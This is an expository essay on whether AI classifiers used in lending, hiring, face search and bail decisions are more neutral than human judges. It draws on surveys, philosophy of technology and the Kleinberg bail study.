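# Are AI classifiers more neutral than human judgement?

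## The claim that machines judge more neutrally than people

A classifier is a computer system that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a CV, to one of several categories. Banks use classifiers to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who probably won't. Police forces use closely related software to search stored photographs for a suspect's face, and some employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to read applications or conduct interviews. People used to do all of this sorting and still do much of it, but people have prejudices, and many hope that machines have none. *How fair does AI seem in job interviews* (2026), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), gives AI's reputation for being less biased as an important reason, besides saving time, why employers use it for interviews.

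The strong version of this claim is that a machine cannot be biased at all. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in 2020 that machine learning algorithms, which extract rules from examples, are only complicated formulas. He said they contain no knowledge of race or gender, so they can no more be racist than the equation of a straight line, y = ax + b. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) combines this argument with another view common among AI researchers, that the human mind is itself an algorithm. Together, the two views imply that people cannot be biased, which is absurd. The paper proposes instead that a general learning algorithm has no social bias before it is given any data. That seems about right, but it is a much weaker claim, and it doesn't apply to the trained classifiers that employers use to screen job applicants.

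The weak version only compares. The Genetic Literacy Project, a science-communication site, carried it in the form of a joke about two campers and a bear: the one who puts on running shoes doesn't have to outrun the bear, only the other camper. A machine, likewise, need only be less biased than the alternative. The philosopher Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), words it more cautiously: ethically programmed systems, with enough human supervision, will avoid mistakes and biases at least as well as people working alone. (She thinks some decisions should stay with people even if this is true.)

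A column in Verdict, a business-technology site, makes about as good a case for the weak version as any its supporters have offered. It argues that criminal sentences vary with the judge, that teachers mark the same paper differently depending on who they think wrote it, and that managers hire people who resemble them. A machine has no bad moods, no career to protect and no group of its own to favour. Analysts can also check whether its data represent the population, as they would with a survey sample, and make corrections without the resentment people show when confronted with their own prejudices. The column concedes that biased data produce biased outputs, and it predicts that machines and people will get the best results by working together.

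The strongest argument for this claim is probably that people can find and correct a machine's bias. An auditor can run one classifier on ten thousand invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and no judge would agree to an equivalent test. But the fact that someone could find and correct a system's bias doesn't mean anyone has, and auditors can only check if the owner lets them.

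### An older ideal

The hope that machines will judge more neutrally than people is older than computers. In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison date an ideal they call mechanical objectivity to the middle of the nineteenth century. Until then, the makers of scientific atlases had used their trained judgement to draw perfect specimens, correcting the irregularities of real ones. Their successors distrusted that judgement and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. The physicist Arthur Worthington, for example, drew the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical for years, until he saw in photographs how irregular they were.

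Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials whom outsiders distrust adopt numerical rules to shield themselves from the charge of favouritism. His examples include the cost-benefit calculations of the US Army Corps of Engineers. If he is right, a rule can spread because it protects the people who use it, whether or not it leads to better decisions than their own judgement would.

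In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies that compared the forecasts of clinicians and other trained judges with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts concerned questions such as who would do well in training or return to crime after parole. In nearly all the studies, the formula was at least as accurate as the experts. But Meehl compared only overall accuracy, so his result leaves open whether the formulas' errors fell evenly on different groups of people.

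### What people expect of machines

Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) has the most detailed survey figures, from American adults in December 2022. 47% thought AI would do better than humans at treating all job applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would do worse. Of those who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, 53% expected more use of AI to ease it and 13% expected it to make the problem worse. Among Black adults who saw a problem, these figures were 47% and 20%. Yet 66% of all respondents would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Their most common reason was that AI would miss the human side of an applicant, and only 3% of them mentioned bias in the system's design.

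Later polls are mixed. TrendWatching's *54% trust AI not to discriminate, outpacing trust in humans* reports on a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos. In 29 of 32 countries, more respondents trusted AI not to discriminate than trusted people not to. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that only 38% of Britons trusted AI not to discriminate in 2026, but this figure doesn't show whether they trusted people more. Job seekers seem more hostile to AI. The Independent's *Recruiters admit to using AI robots for job interviews* (2026) reports that 63% of 1,100 candidates called AI-led recruitment less fair than human judgement. The trade site StaffingHub cites a 2023 American poll in which 49% of employed job seekers thought AI tools were more biased than human recruiters. The poll's sponsor, the American Staffing Association, represents recruitment firms, which is a reason for some caution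 about the result.

"Treats everyone in the same way", "does not discriminate" and "is fair" are different properties, so these numbers should not be read as one opinion rising and falling. Someone can coherently believe that a machine treats everyone in the same way but is not fair.

In *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, Jago and Laurin (2022) ran seven studies and traced the expectation that algorithms discriminate less than people to two beliefs, that algorithms are more accurate and that they are less emotional. People who feared discrimination against themselves were therefore more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found a related belief, shared by members of stigmatised groups, that an algorithm applies its rules regardless of whom it is judging. This belief led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing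 to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory, presumably because they reasoned that if an impartial machine ranks women lower, the fault must lie with the women.

People can think a machine is more impartial than a person and still prefer to be judged by the person. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where an experienced manager decides and one where an AI program does. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.2. Still, 76.7% chose the manager, and participants generally thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that the machine would not take his or her charm into account. In a second experiment, with 369 people, the human decider had known preferences. 63% of participants chose the human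 when those preferences favoured them, compared with 19% when the preferences went against them. The instructions in that experiment described the program as blind to race, gender, age and class, so its results show when people want an impartial judge, and only the first experiment bears on whether they think a machine is one.

Expectations also affect how people react to discrimination. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies in which sex discrimination in hiring angered people less when an algorithm was responsible, because they thought it was less motivated by prejudice. This finding may not be stable. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster that shares an author with the earlier work, reports the reverse. In its four studies,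 with 1,252 participants, people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act.

### How a classifier reaches its answer

Whether machines judge more neutrally than people depends on how they work and on who decides what at each stage. One example is a bank that wants to automate its lending.

The bank begins by choosing a target, the quantity or label that it will train the system to predict. The target has to be something the bank's files record, such as "repaid the loan in full within three years" rather than "a good customer". Often the recorded quantity is a proxy, a stand-in for what one really cares about, as when a police force uses arrests in place of crimes. The bank also needs a category scheme, the list of categories that the classifier may choose from, which here are "will repay" and "will not repay". Before any of this, somebody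 has decided that the problem deserves a classifier. Raicu, in *On Biased Humans and Algorithms* (2023), recalls a tool that mapped the risk of white-collar crime, which technologists made for the magazine *New Inquiry* to criticize police software that forecasts only traditional kinds of crime.

Next the bank collects examples and uses its own records to label each one "repaid" or "did not repay". Photographs and text often have no such record, so the developer hires annotators to look at each example and label it by hand. Somebody must also decide which years and branches to include and what to do about gaps. Even well-meant choices can skew the data. Bridewell and colleagues describe a developer who notices too few low-income households in the data and makes up the shortfall with households from one convenient region. This balances the totals, but the system learns what poverty looks like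 only in that region.

Then comes training. In the simplest case the classifier is Domingos's straight line, where x is an applicant's income, y is the score, and a and b are numbers that nobody has fixed yet. Give each past borrower i a label yᵢ of 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "did not repay". The training program looks for the a and b that make this sum as small as possible:

(y₁ − (ax₁ + b))² + (y₂ − (ax₂ + b))² + … , with one term for every past borrower.

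Each term measures how far the formula's score was from what happened. Large systems have millions or billions of adjustable numbers and take in far more than income, but the principle is the same. The strong version of the belief is wrong because, although the form of the equation contains nothing about race or class, the trained values of a and b reflect the bank's past. Suppose the bank once charged higher interest in one district and more borrowers there defaulted as a result. A formula that takes the district as an input will then give lower scores to everyone who lives there, even if nobody meant to disadvantage them.

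People also choose the form of the equation and the measure of error. Bridewell and colleagues point out that if the true relationship is a curve such as y = x², a straight line will fit it badly no matter how much data the developer collects.

What comes out is a score, say between 0 and 1, for each new applicant. A score is not yet a decision. For that the bank sets a cut-off (technical sources call it the threshold) and lends to everyone above it. Take 1,000 invented applicants, of whom 800 would in fact repay. The base rate, the share of a group for whom the right answer is yes, is then 80%. The outcome at two possible cut-offs might look like this:

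| | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who repay | 760 | 640 |
| Loans to people who default (false positives) | 60 | 20 |
| Refusals of people who would have repaid (misses) | 40 | 160 |
| Refusals of people who would have defaulted | 140 | 180 |

A false positive is a yes where the right answer is no. A miss, which technical sources call a false negative, is a no where the right answer is yes. With the higher cut-off, false positives fall from 60 to 20 and misses rise from 40 to 160, so the system makes 180 errors instead of 100. The bank may well still prefer the higher cut-off. As Susienka points out, a bank can aim to keep out risky borrowers rather than to be right as often as possible, and creditworthy people are refused as a result.

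The share of approved loans that go bad depends on the base rate, the proportion of applicants who would repay. At the lower cut-off, the system approves 95% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default, and about 7% of its loans go bad. In a second group of 1,000 where only half would repay, the same approval rates produce 475 good loans and 150 bad ones, so 24% go bad.

A face search works a little differently, because its categories are individual people. A network is trained to turn each photograph into a long list of numbers, so that pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The system computes the list for a new image, say a still from a shop camera, compares it with the list for every stored photograph, and ranks the photographs from most to least similar. The operator sees the top few, or all those above a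 cut-off. Some photograph always ranks first, so if the person in the shop is not in the database, a search without a strict cut-off is certain to put forward a wrong face.

### Five claims in one

"Machines are more neutral" combines several claims, each of which can be true or false separately. Each has a strong form (the machine has the property) and a weak form (the machine has more of the property than people do).

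1. Machines are consistent: the same case gets the same answer on Monday and on Friday. Pew's question about treating applicants in the same way comes closest to this, and Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, from November 2026, suggests that consistency across many conversations may help AI find the right applicants. A classifier that rejects everyone from one town is also perfectly consistent.

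2. Machines hold no prejudice. If prejudice means hostility or a motive, this is plausible for a formula like the bank's. If it also covers a learned tendency to mark some people down because of their group, the training data can supply one.

3. Machines err equally often for every group, in false positives and in misses. Neither of the first two claims guarantees this. A face-search system can be consistent and free of malice and still confuse the members of one group more often, because its developers trained it on few of their photographs.

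4. The categories are value-free, so that the machine merely finds distinctions that exist anyway. "Repaid in full" looks safe enough. "Suitable candidate" does not.

5. Machines serve no one's interests. The program gains nothing from a loan, but the bank that chose 0.7 over 0.5 does. This claim lies nearest to neutrality in the strict sense, the condition that no value outside a system's aim affects its results, and it concerns the people who set the system up at least as much as the software.

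## What neutrality means and whether a classifier can have it

In 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress that his company delivers search results "in a neutral way". In 2024 Pope Francis said that the calculations behind artificial intelligence are neither objective nor neutral. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, collects many statements of both kinds. Some of these speakers contradict each other, but others may only seem to, because people use "neutral" to mean different things. It can mean that a tool has no moral character of its own, that someone reached a conclusion using only considerations that lead to the truth, or that nothing outside a system's purpose influenced its results. A classifier could be neutral in one of these senses but not in the others.

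### Neutral tools

On a common view, a tool is neutral and only its use is good or bad. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who compares technology to a hammer that can build a house or break a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry, who extends the comparison to software. According to Fry, no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Militaries wanted satellite navigation for launching nuclear missiles, and it now also helps people deliver pizzas.

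The fullest defence comes from Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. If an artefact contained values in any non-trivial sense, people could identify those values from the artefact.
2. People cannot do this.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

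The standard counterexample is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses made them too low for buses to keep Black people who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians have disputed this. Pitt imagines a blueprint of such a bridge and asks someone to point to the value in it. The bridge's height and the roadbed's depth are both numbers, and nothing in the drawing marks either as racist.

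Miller rejects both premises. Values can be present without anyone noticing them. Some city benches, for example, have high bars that divide them into single seats so that homeless people can't lie down, and most passers-by never wonder why the bars are there. Designers also sometimes write their values down, as the makers of a game for teaching girls to program did when they listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and has those features for no other good reason.

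Heyndels finds this reply unconvincing but thinks Pitt is wrong anyway. He argues that a list of bricks and measurements describes a bridge only as a physical object. To describe it as a bridge, you have to say what its makers intended it to do, and evidence about intentions and functions can be evidence about values. He also points out that the strong form of the thesis covers every possible artefact. A single possible counterexample would refute it, so it hardly matters whether Winner got his history right.

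This seems correct, but it shows only that an artefact can carry values, not which artefacts do. Miller's test would probably catch few classifiers, because a bank that uses an applicant's district as an input can usually reply that district helps to predict default. He offers the test as a sufficient condition, so a classifier that doesn't meet it may still embody values. The demand to point to the value is even harder to meet for a trained network, whose millions of numbers reveal less than a blueprint does, but an auditor can still test what the network favours.

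### The value-free ideal in science

Philosophers of science have a separate debate about whether values may influence what scientists conclude. Critics in this debate attack a position called the value-free ideal. The name is slightly misleading because, as the philosopher Heather Douglas has pointed out, the ideal allows epistemic values, which help people get at the truth. Thomas Kuhn's 1977 list of such values consists of accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The ideal excludes ethical, social and political values, but only from inference. A scientist may take up cancer research out of compassion or ambition, but may not accept a result for those reasons.

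In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could not build an algorithm that meets this standard. She starts from the premise that data alone never determine what to conclude about new cases. Suppose a bank knows whether each applicant has a job and whether they own a home, which makes four kinds of applicant. If the bank has records for only three kinds, those records are compatible with the fourth kind either repaying or defaulting. Any method that gives an answer has to add an assumption, such as that similar applicants behave similarly, and then somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

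Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, makes a related argument from the "No Free Lunch" theorem. In the bank's case, if repayment and default by the fourth kind of applicant count as equally likely, every method of predicting it is right half the time. More generally, the theorem shows that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all the ways unseen cases could turn out. Dotan concludes that predictive accuracy can't by itself favour one theory over another, and that non-epistemic values are the natural way to fill the gap. The last step seems insufficiently supported, because the average gives full weight to worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and nobody who uses a classifier believes they live in one. Assuming some regularity in the world is a bet about what is true, and it needn't have anything to do with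 ethics or politics.

A different objection comes from the philosopher Helen Longino, who doubts that anyone can separate epistemic values from other values. Even a criterion that looks purely truth-seeking, such as agreement with accepted theories, will favour new theories that ignore women if the accepted ones did. Johnson illustrates a similar point about simplicity with the sleeping pill Ambien. American regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes, because the trials had not taken into account average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, which left many women unfit to drive the next morning.

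The Ambien case shows how a "simple" assumption can harm one group when it is wrong. It is weaker evidence that truth-seeking values are really political, because the assumption was false, and a researcher who cared only about the truth would have wanted to know that.

In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Sterkenburg raises a similar objection. He finds some of the arguments from underdetermined data to values "too quick", since machine learning textbooks contain plenty of reasons for preferring one algorithm to another that do seem to be about truth. He also warns against calling an algorithm value-laden just because a value appears somewhere in its causal history. By that standard every algorithm is value-laden, because somebody wanted it built. The better question is whether values give engineers reasons for their design choices. Even so, he concludes, much like Johnson, that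 engineers who put these epistemic considerations into practice inevitably make some judgements that aren't epistemic.

Values can also affect what a whole field counts as success. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) describe how, after a deep neural network succeeded in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, researchers increasingly judged methods in settings with a lot of data and computing power, where such networks do best. Other methods can often do better with small datasets. Dotan and Milli argue that the new standard favoured the centralisation of power over privacy and the environment. Neural networks have since become more dominant, and an engineer who picks one today because it scores best is relying on a standard that other people chose.

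### Neutrality relative to an aim

The value-free ideal fits a system meant to find something out. It fits less well when a system ranks web pages or job applicants, because there may be no truth to find. Phillips-Brown therefore proposes a more general definition, based mostly on examples about people. A scientist discards evidence that a pandemic virus came from a great power's laboratory because publishing it might start a conflict. A tour guide takes visitors to shops that pay him a commission instead of to the local attractions. He also includes a photocopier that won't copy banknotes. In each case, something other than the aim (finding the truth, showing the sights, copying) has influenced the result.

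He defines a system as neutral only if values external to its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. The value-free ideal is the special case in which the aim is truth. His definition gives a necessary condition for neutrality, which is all he needs to argue that a system isn't neutral.

A claim that a system is neutral means little until someone has stated the system's aim. Phillips-Brown adopts the philosopher Jessie Munton's view that giving relevant results is part of what it is to be a search engine and making a profit is not, even though companies run search engines to make money. This is plausible for search engines, which are a familiar kind of thing with a recognised purpose, but less clear for a classifier that a bank has built to order. The bank could describe the aim as finding people who will repay or as finding profitable customers, and under the second description,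 profit is no longer an external value.

Neutrality in this sense is descriptive. We can determine whether a system is neutral by identifying which values influenced its results, without approving or disapproving of those values. Fairness is normative, because to call a decision unfair is to say that it wronged someone and should have been different.

A system can have either property without the other. The photocopier isn't neutral, but hardly anybody feels wronged by it. In December 2016, the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page of Holocaust denial from the neo-Nazi group Stormfront. Google explained that its algorithms calculate a page's relevance to the query. The page was relevant in that it addressed the question. An engine that ranked pages purely by relevance could therefore have put it near the top without the influence of any outside value, and the result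 would still not have been a good one.

In Phillips-Brown's hiring example, an employer keeps all values concerning sex or race, hostile or friendly, out of the weights its system gives to different qualifications. He calls this local neutrality; global neutrality excludes external values of every kind. Women might still do worse under the chosen weights than under other, equally defensible ones. They would then have grounds for complaint, even though no view about women had influenced the system.

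### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine can be globally neutral, and that the same goes for many other systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The aim, such as relevance or ability, has several dimensions.
2. For at least some uses, no weighting of those dimensions is privileged over all the others.
3. So the aim doesn't settle how to rank the candidates.
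4. The system has to rank them anyway, so some value other than the aim must help to settle the order.

By his definition, the system is then not neutral.

His main example is a search for "hurricane". A detailed page explains how hurricanes form, describes the unremarkable Hurricane Hortense, and discusses forest fires. A brief page covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The detailed page is more informative, but the brief one does better on salience, since far more people talk about Katrina than Hortense, and on similarity, since tornadoes are more like hurricanes than forest fires are. Which page is more relevant overall?

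Some invented numbers show how much depends on the weights. Take only two dimensions, and let the detailed page score 8 for informativeness and 2 for salience, while the brief page scores 5 and 6. If informativeness gets a weight of w and salience gets 1 − w, the totals are:

detailed page: 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

brief page: 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w

The detailed page comes first when w is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. An engineer who sets w at 0.6 therefore gets a different order from one who sets it at 0.5, and neither can justify the choice by appealing to "relevance" alone.

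The argument depends most on its second premise, which Phillips-Brown supports with a comparison to basketball. If Jack dribbles better than Nashid but shoots worse, there may be no fact about who is more skilled. Many philosophers accept this kind of incomparability, but some, including Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl, argue against it. If the critics are right, there is always a fact about which page is more relevant, and an engineer who honestly tried to estimate it would be pursuing only relevance. Getting the weights wrong would not by itself mean that an outside value had influenced her. The argument therefore needs incomparability, but only in some cases, which is all Phillips-Brown assumes.

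The fourth premise is also less innocent than it looks. Suppose the engineer never thinks about the weights and leaves them at whatever the software came with. It is a bit of a stretch to say that a value settled the ranking, unless saving time counts as one. (It probably should, at least when a company is paying for the time.)

### Two objections

One could object that the user's purpose fixes the weights. Phillips-Brown retells an old story in which a priest asks the imprisoned bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answers that that was where the money was. Someone who types the same question into a search engine while planning a robbery wants to read about the takings and the risk of arrest, while someone with the priest's purpose wants to read about Sutton's character. What is relevant depends on who is asking and why, so there may be a correct weighting for each purpose.

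Phillips-Brown grants that some purposes determine how to weigh salience against informativeness, but he thinks others don't. He imagines a child who searches for "hurricanes" out of general curiosity about them. Her purpose doesn't determine how much weight salience should get relative to informativeness.

This reply is convincing for search engines, since people often use them to explore. The objection is stronger for classifiers with a narrow job. The purpose settles nearly everything when an employer needs somebody with a valid licence who can start driving a lorry on Monday, but much less when the employer wants a good manager. How widely the argument applies therefore depends on how precisely someone can state a system's purpose.

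The other objection is that a random choice is neutral, so the engineer could draw the weights by lot. Phillips-Brown answers with a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. It promises to choose at random, but it could do this in more than one way:

| | Each Democrat's chance | Each Republican's chance | Chance that a Democrat is chosen | Chance that a Republican is chosen |
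|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one of the six candidates | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 4/6 |
| Draw a party, then one of its candidates | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With four Republican candidates and two Democrats, a draw among all six gives each person an equal chance but gives the Republicans twice the Democrats' chance as a party. Drawing a party first makes the parties equal, but each Democrat then has twice the chance of each Republican. No lottery can equalise both while the parties have different numbers of candidates, so somebody has to decide beforehand which kind of equality matters.

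The same problem affects the hurricane pages. If the engineer draws w evenly from all the values between 0 and 1, the detailed page comes first with probability 3/7, or about 43%. If she draws instead from three presets (only informativeness, only salience, or half of each), the detailed page comes first under only one of them, so its probability is about 33%. Both procedures are random, but they favour the two pages to different degrees.

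So random choice doesn't make global neutrality possible. It can still be neutral in the respect people care about, and this may be worth more than Phillips-Brown's reply suggests. For example, two applicants whose qualifications are incomparable might both prefer a coin toss to a choice based on the hiring manager's tastes.

### Where the argument stops

Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is impossible for "many—if not most" algorithmic systems, which leaves room for exceptions. For example, a system might judge whether two photographs show the same person, which is a question with a correct answer. The system may have to weigh the shape of the jaw against the distance between the eyes, but there is a reason to prefer some weights to others, because they give the right answer more often. Developers can check this by testing the system on pairs of photographs for which they already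 know the answer.

No record contains the right answer to the question "Is this person employable?" One applicant may be brilliant but quarrelsome and another reliable but slow, and at best a record contains what some manager thought of them. The word "employable" also evaluates the person it describes. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) discusses such terms, which philosophers call thick concepts. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how they tend to behave and praises them for it. "Intelligence" is also a thick concept, and so is "health" as the World Health Organization defines it, which requires complete physical, mental and social well-being.

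Some intelligence researchers have tried to avoid value judgements by proposing to study only *g*, a statistical factor that captures what people's scores on different mental tests have in common. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability. To study narrower abilities, researchers still have to decide which ones matter, and they disagree about how to divide them up. An employer could similarly replace "employable" with "still in the job after a year", which is a matter of fact, just as "repaid in full within three years" is. But choosing that substitute is a value judgement, and somebody else might have chosen "sold the most" or "got on with colleagues".

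Many practical cases fall between the face match and the job applicant. Phillips-Brown describes a pre-trial system that gives each defendant a single score for two risks, committing a crime and failing to appear in court. Each prediction can in principle be right or wrong, because the event either will or won't happen. But if one defendant is slightly more likely to commit a crime and another is slightly more likely to miss the hearing, the predictions alone don't determine whose combined score should be higher. Vague categories can cause the same problem. If a child-welfare system sorts cases into low, medium and high risk, someone has to decide whether "high" begins at a 10%, 20% or 50% chance of abuse, because the word itself doesn't specify a threshold.

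Even the face-matching system involves a value judgement. It needs a cut-off, and where to put it depends on how bad a wrong match is compared with a missed one. This is an example of inductive risk, a problem philosophers have discussed since Richard Rudner in 1953. Face matching is different because whether two photos show the same person doesn't depend on anyone's values, so people can at least measure how often the system is wrong.

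### Whether only people can be biased

On an opposing view, most of this discussion is about the wrong thing, because only a being that can follow or break rules can be fair or unfair, and a classifier can't. People call food healthy because of what it does for those who eat it, although the food itself has no health. Similarly, "an unfair algorithm" would be shorthand for unfair things that people do with algorithms, and all the responsibility would lie with the designers, owners and users.

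An essay on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains why this kind of view is attractive. For most of history, every technology has needed a human to conceive, create and use it, so there has always been someone to praise or blame. The essay adds that this would change if a technology developed its own preferences and acted on them. The bank's lending formula has no preferences, so the view may well be right about it.

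But if it is right, it doesn't support the claim that machines are neutral judges. Sterkenburg already treats an algorithm's values as a matter of its engineers' choices. Phillips-Brown's definition works equally well on this understanding, because an external value can influence a ranking through the person who set the weights. And a machine that lacks prejudice only because it has no moral properties is impartial only in the sense that a hammer is. A manager who turns down an applicant with a low score can't defend the decision by saying the machine has no malice.

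Heyndels notes that developers can use the thesis that technology is neutral to evade responsibility for bad consequences. This is odd, because if all the good and bad lies in what people do, people ought to be more answerable. In practice, a bank, a software supplier, a team of annotators and a loan officer may each have done a small part of the work, and perhaps none of them foresaw the harm. In such a case it is true that people are responsible, but unclear which people. Miller argues that technologists keep their moral responsibilities even if the thesis is false and their products embody values.

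Phillips-Brown calls neutrality a "false ideal and faulty shield". When a company answers an accusation of wrongdoing by saying its system is neutral, it is claiming something that isn't good in itself and that, for many systems, can't be true.

### Human judges by the same standard

The argument about dimensions and weights applies to people as well as computers. A manager who ranks applicants by how qualified they are has to weigh experience against references, just as a classifier does. If no weighting is privileged, some other value influences her ranking too. Johnson similarly notes that a mathematical result on conflicting fairness criteria applies to any decision procedure, human or mechanical. So the strong claim that machines are neutral fails for a great many classifiers, but an employer who went back to human judges would not get neutrality either.

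The same exception applies to people as to machines. When a border officer compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph, there is a correct answer, and she could in principle judge the likeness without being influenced by any outside value. That would not guarantee that her judgement was accurate.

Classifiers and people differ in how values enter their decisions. A classifier with fixed weights applies them to everyone until somebody changes them. A manager can count experience heavily for one applicant and lightly for the next, perhaps without noticing and perhaps because she likes one of them better. She can also see that her usual weights suit an unusual applicant badly and adjust them for that applicant.

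The scale at which classifiers are used also matters. Twenty managers are likely to have somewhat different ideas of a good applicant, so someone rejected by one may appeal to another. If twenty employers use the same classifier in the same way, that person can be rejected by all of them for the same reason. Johnson expects machine learning programs' judgements to have wider effects than any individual scientist's, because the programs are fast, efficient and everywhere.

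## Consistency and equal treatment in bail decisions

American bail hearings are one of the best settings for studying how useful a classifier's consistency is. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides, often within minutes, whether the defendant can go home until the trial, must put up money first, or has to wait in jail. The judge's legal task is fairly narrow, which is to release most people while limiting how many fail to appear in court or commit new crimes. Courts record what released defendants do, and in several large cities cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. Researchers can therefore compare judges with one another and with a formula.

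### Noise and bias

Noise is scatter among judgements that ought to agree, and bias is error that leans the same way. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who popularised the distinction in their book *Noise* (2021), rely on a standard statistical identity:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 20%, and three judges estimate it at 20%, 30% and 40%. Their average is 30%, so the bias is 10 points. Their squared errors are 0, 100 and 400, which average about 167. The square of the bias accounts for 100 of this, and the square of the noise for the other 67. A machine that always predicts 30% has the same bias and no noise, so its squared error is only 100. But a machine that always predicts 35% has a squared error of 225, which is higher than the judges' average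 even though the machine is perfectly consistent.

Whether a classifier picks up judges' bias depends largely on what it is trained to predict. If it is trained to predict judges' decisions, it will learn what the typical judge does, including any tendency to treat one group more harshly. It doesn't have to copy the judges if it is trained instead on what defendants did after their release, but those records can also be biased, since an arrest, for instance, is only a proxy for a crime.

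### A simulation with New York's records

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) built a classifier using more than 500,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, and set aside about 200,000 others to test the finished system. It learned from past outcomes to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider flight risk. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. It added up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the ones before it.

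Such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. If the classifier would release a man whom the judge jailed, no record shows whether he would have come back to court. We can't safely assume he would have behaved like a released man with the same file, because the judge may have noticed something the file leaves out, such as whether a supportive family came to the hearing. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds the complication that a judge often only sets an amount of bail, and the defendant then goes home only if he can pay it.

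The chance assignment of cases to judges offers a partial way round the problem. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, and both see the same mix of cases. From the lenient judge's 90, the classifier selects the ten it scores as riskiest to be jailed as well, which leaves 80 to compare with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so their outcomes are on record and don't have to be guessed. If fewer of the classifier's 80 miss court, it chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

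The most lenient fifth of New York's judges released more than 80% of defendants, while the strictest fifth released only about 60%. This gap is one measure of how inconsistent the system was. Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between judges to evaluate a classifier, and found that the classifier could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing only about half as many additional people.

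In this test, the classifier can jail people whom lenient judges released but can't release people whom they jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known figures come from a simulation that re-ranked all defendants and assumed that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar files. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

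"Crime" is slightly misleading here because it refers to failures to appear in court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study for American officials, puts the reduction in other types of crime at 11.1%. The digest also describes an error by the judges, who released about half of the defendants whom the classifier placed in the riskiest 1%. People in this group missed court 3.6 times as often as defendants in general.

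Under the classifier's original release rule, Black and Hispanic people would have made up roughly nine in ten of those jailed, about the same proportion as under the judges. The disparities shrank only when the researchers changed the rule to take account of race, so that these groups' share of the jail population was no larger than their share of all defendants. Failures to appear would then have fallen by 23.0%, slightly less than the 24.7% under the original rule.

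Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, and found that following its predictions would have produced better results than the judges did. The model used only the case file, while the judges also reacted to things outside it, such as a defendant's manner or perhaps their own mood. On balance, these reactions seem to have made their decisions worse. This is probably the study's best evidence that removing noise is valuable in itself.

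### What the simulation leaves open

A simulation can't show how a court would behave once it had the classifier. The Bureau's digest points out that even a perfect model would change nothing if judges were unwilling to use it, and recommends pilot programs. Judges may also have aims that the target omits, such as keeping a parent at home with small children. The largest gains also depend on the guess about what jailed defendants would have done. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in such outcomes rests on assumptions that nobody can verify.

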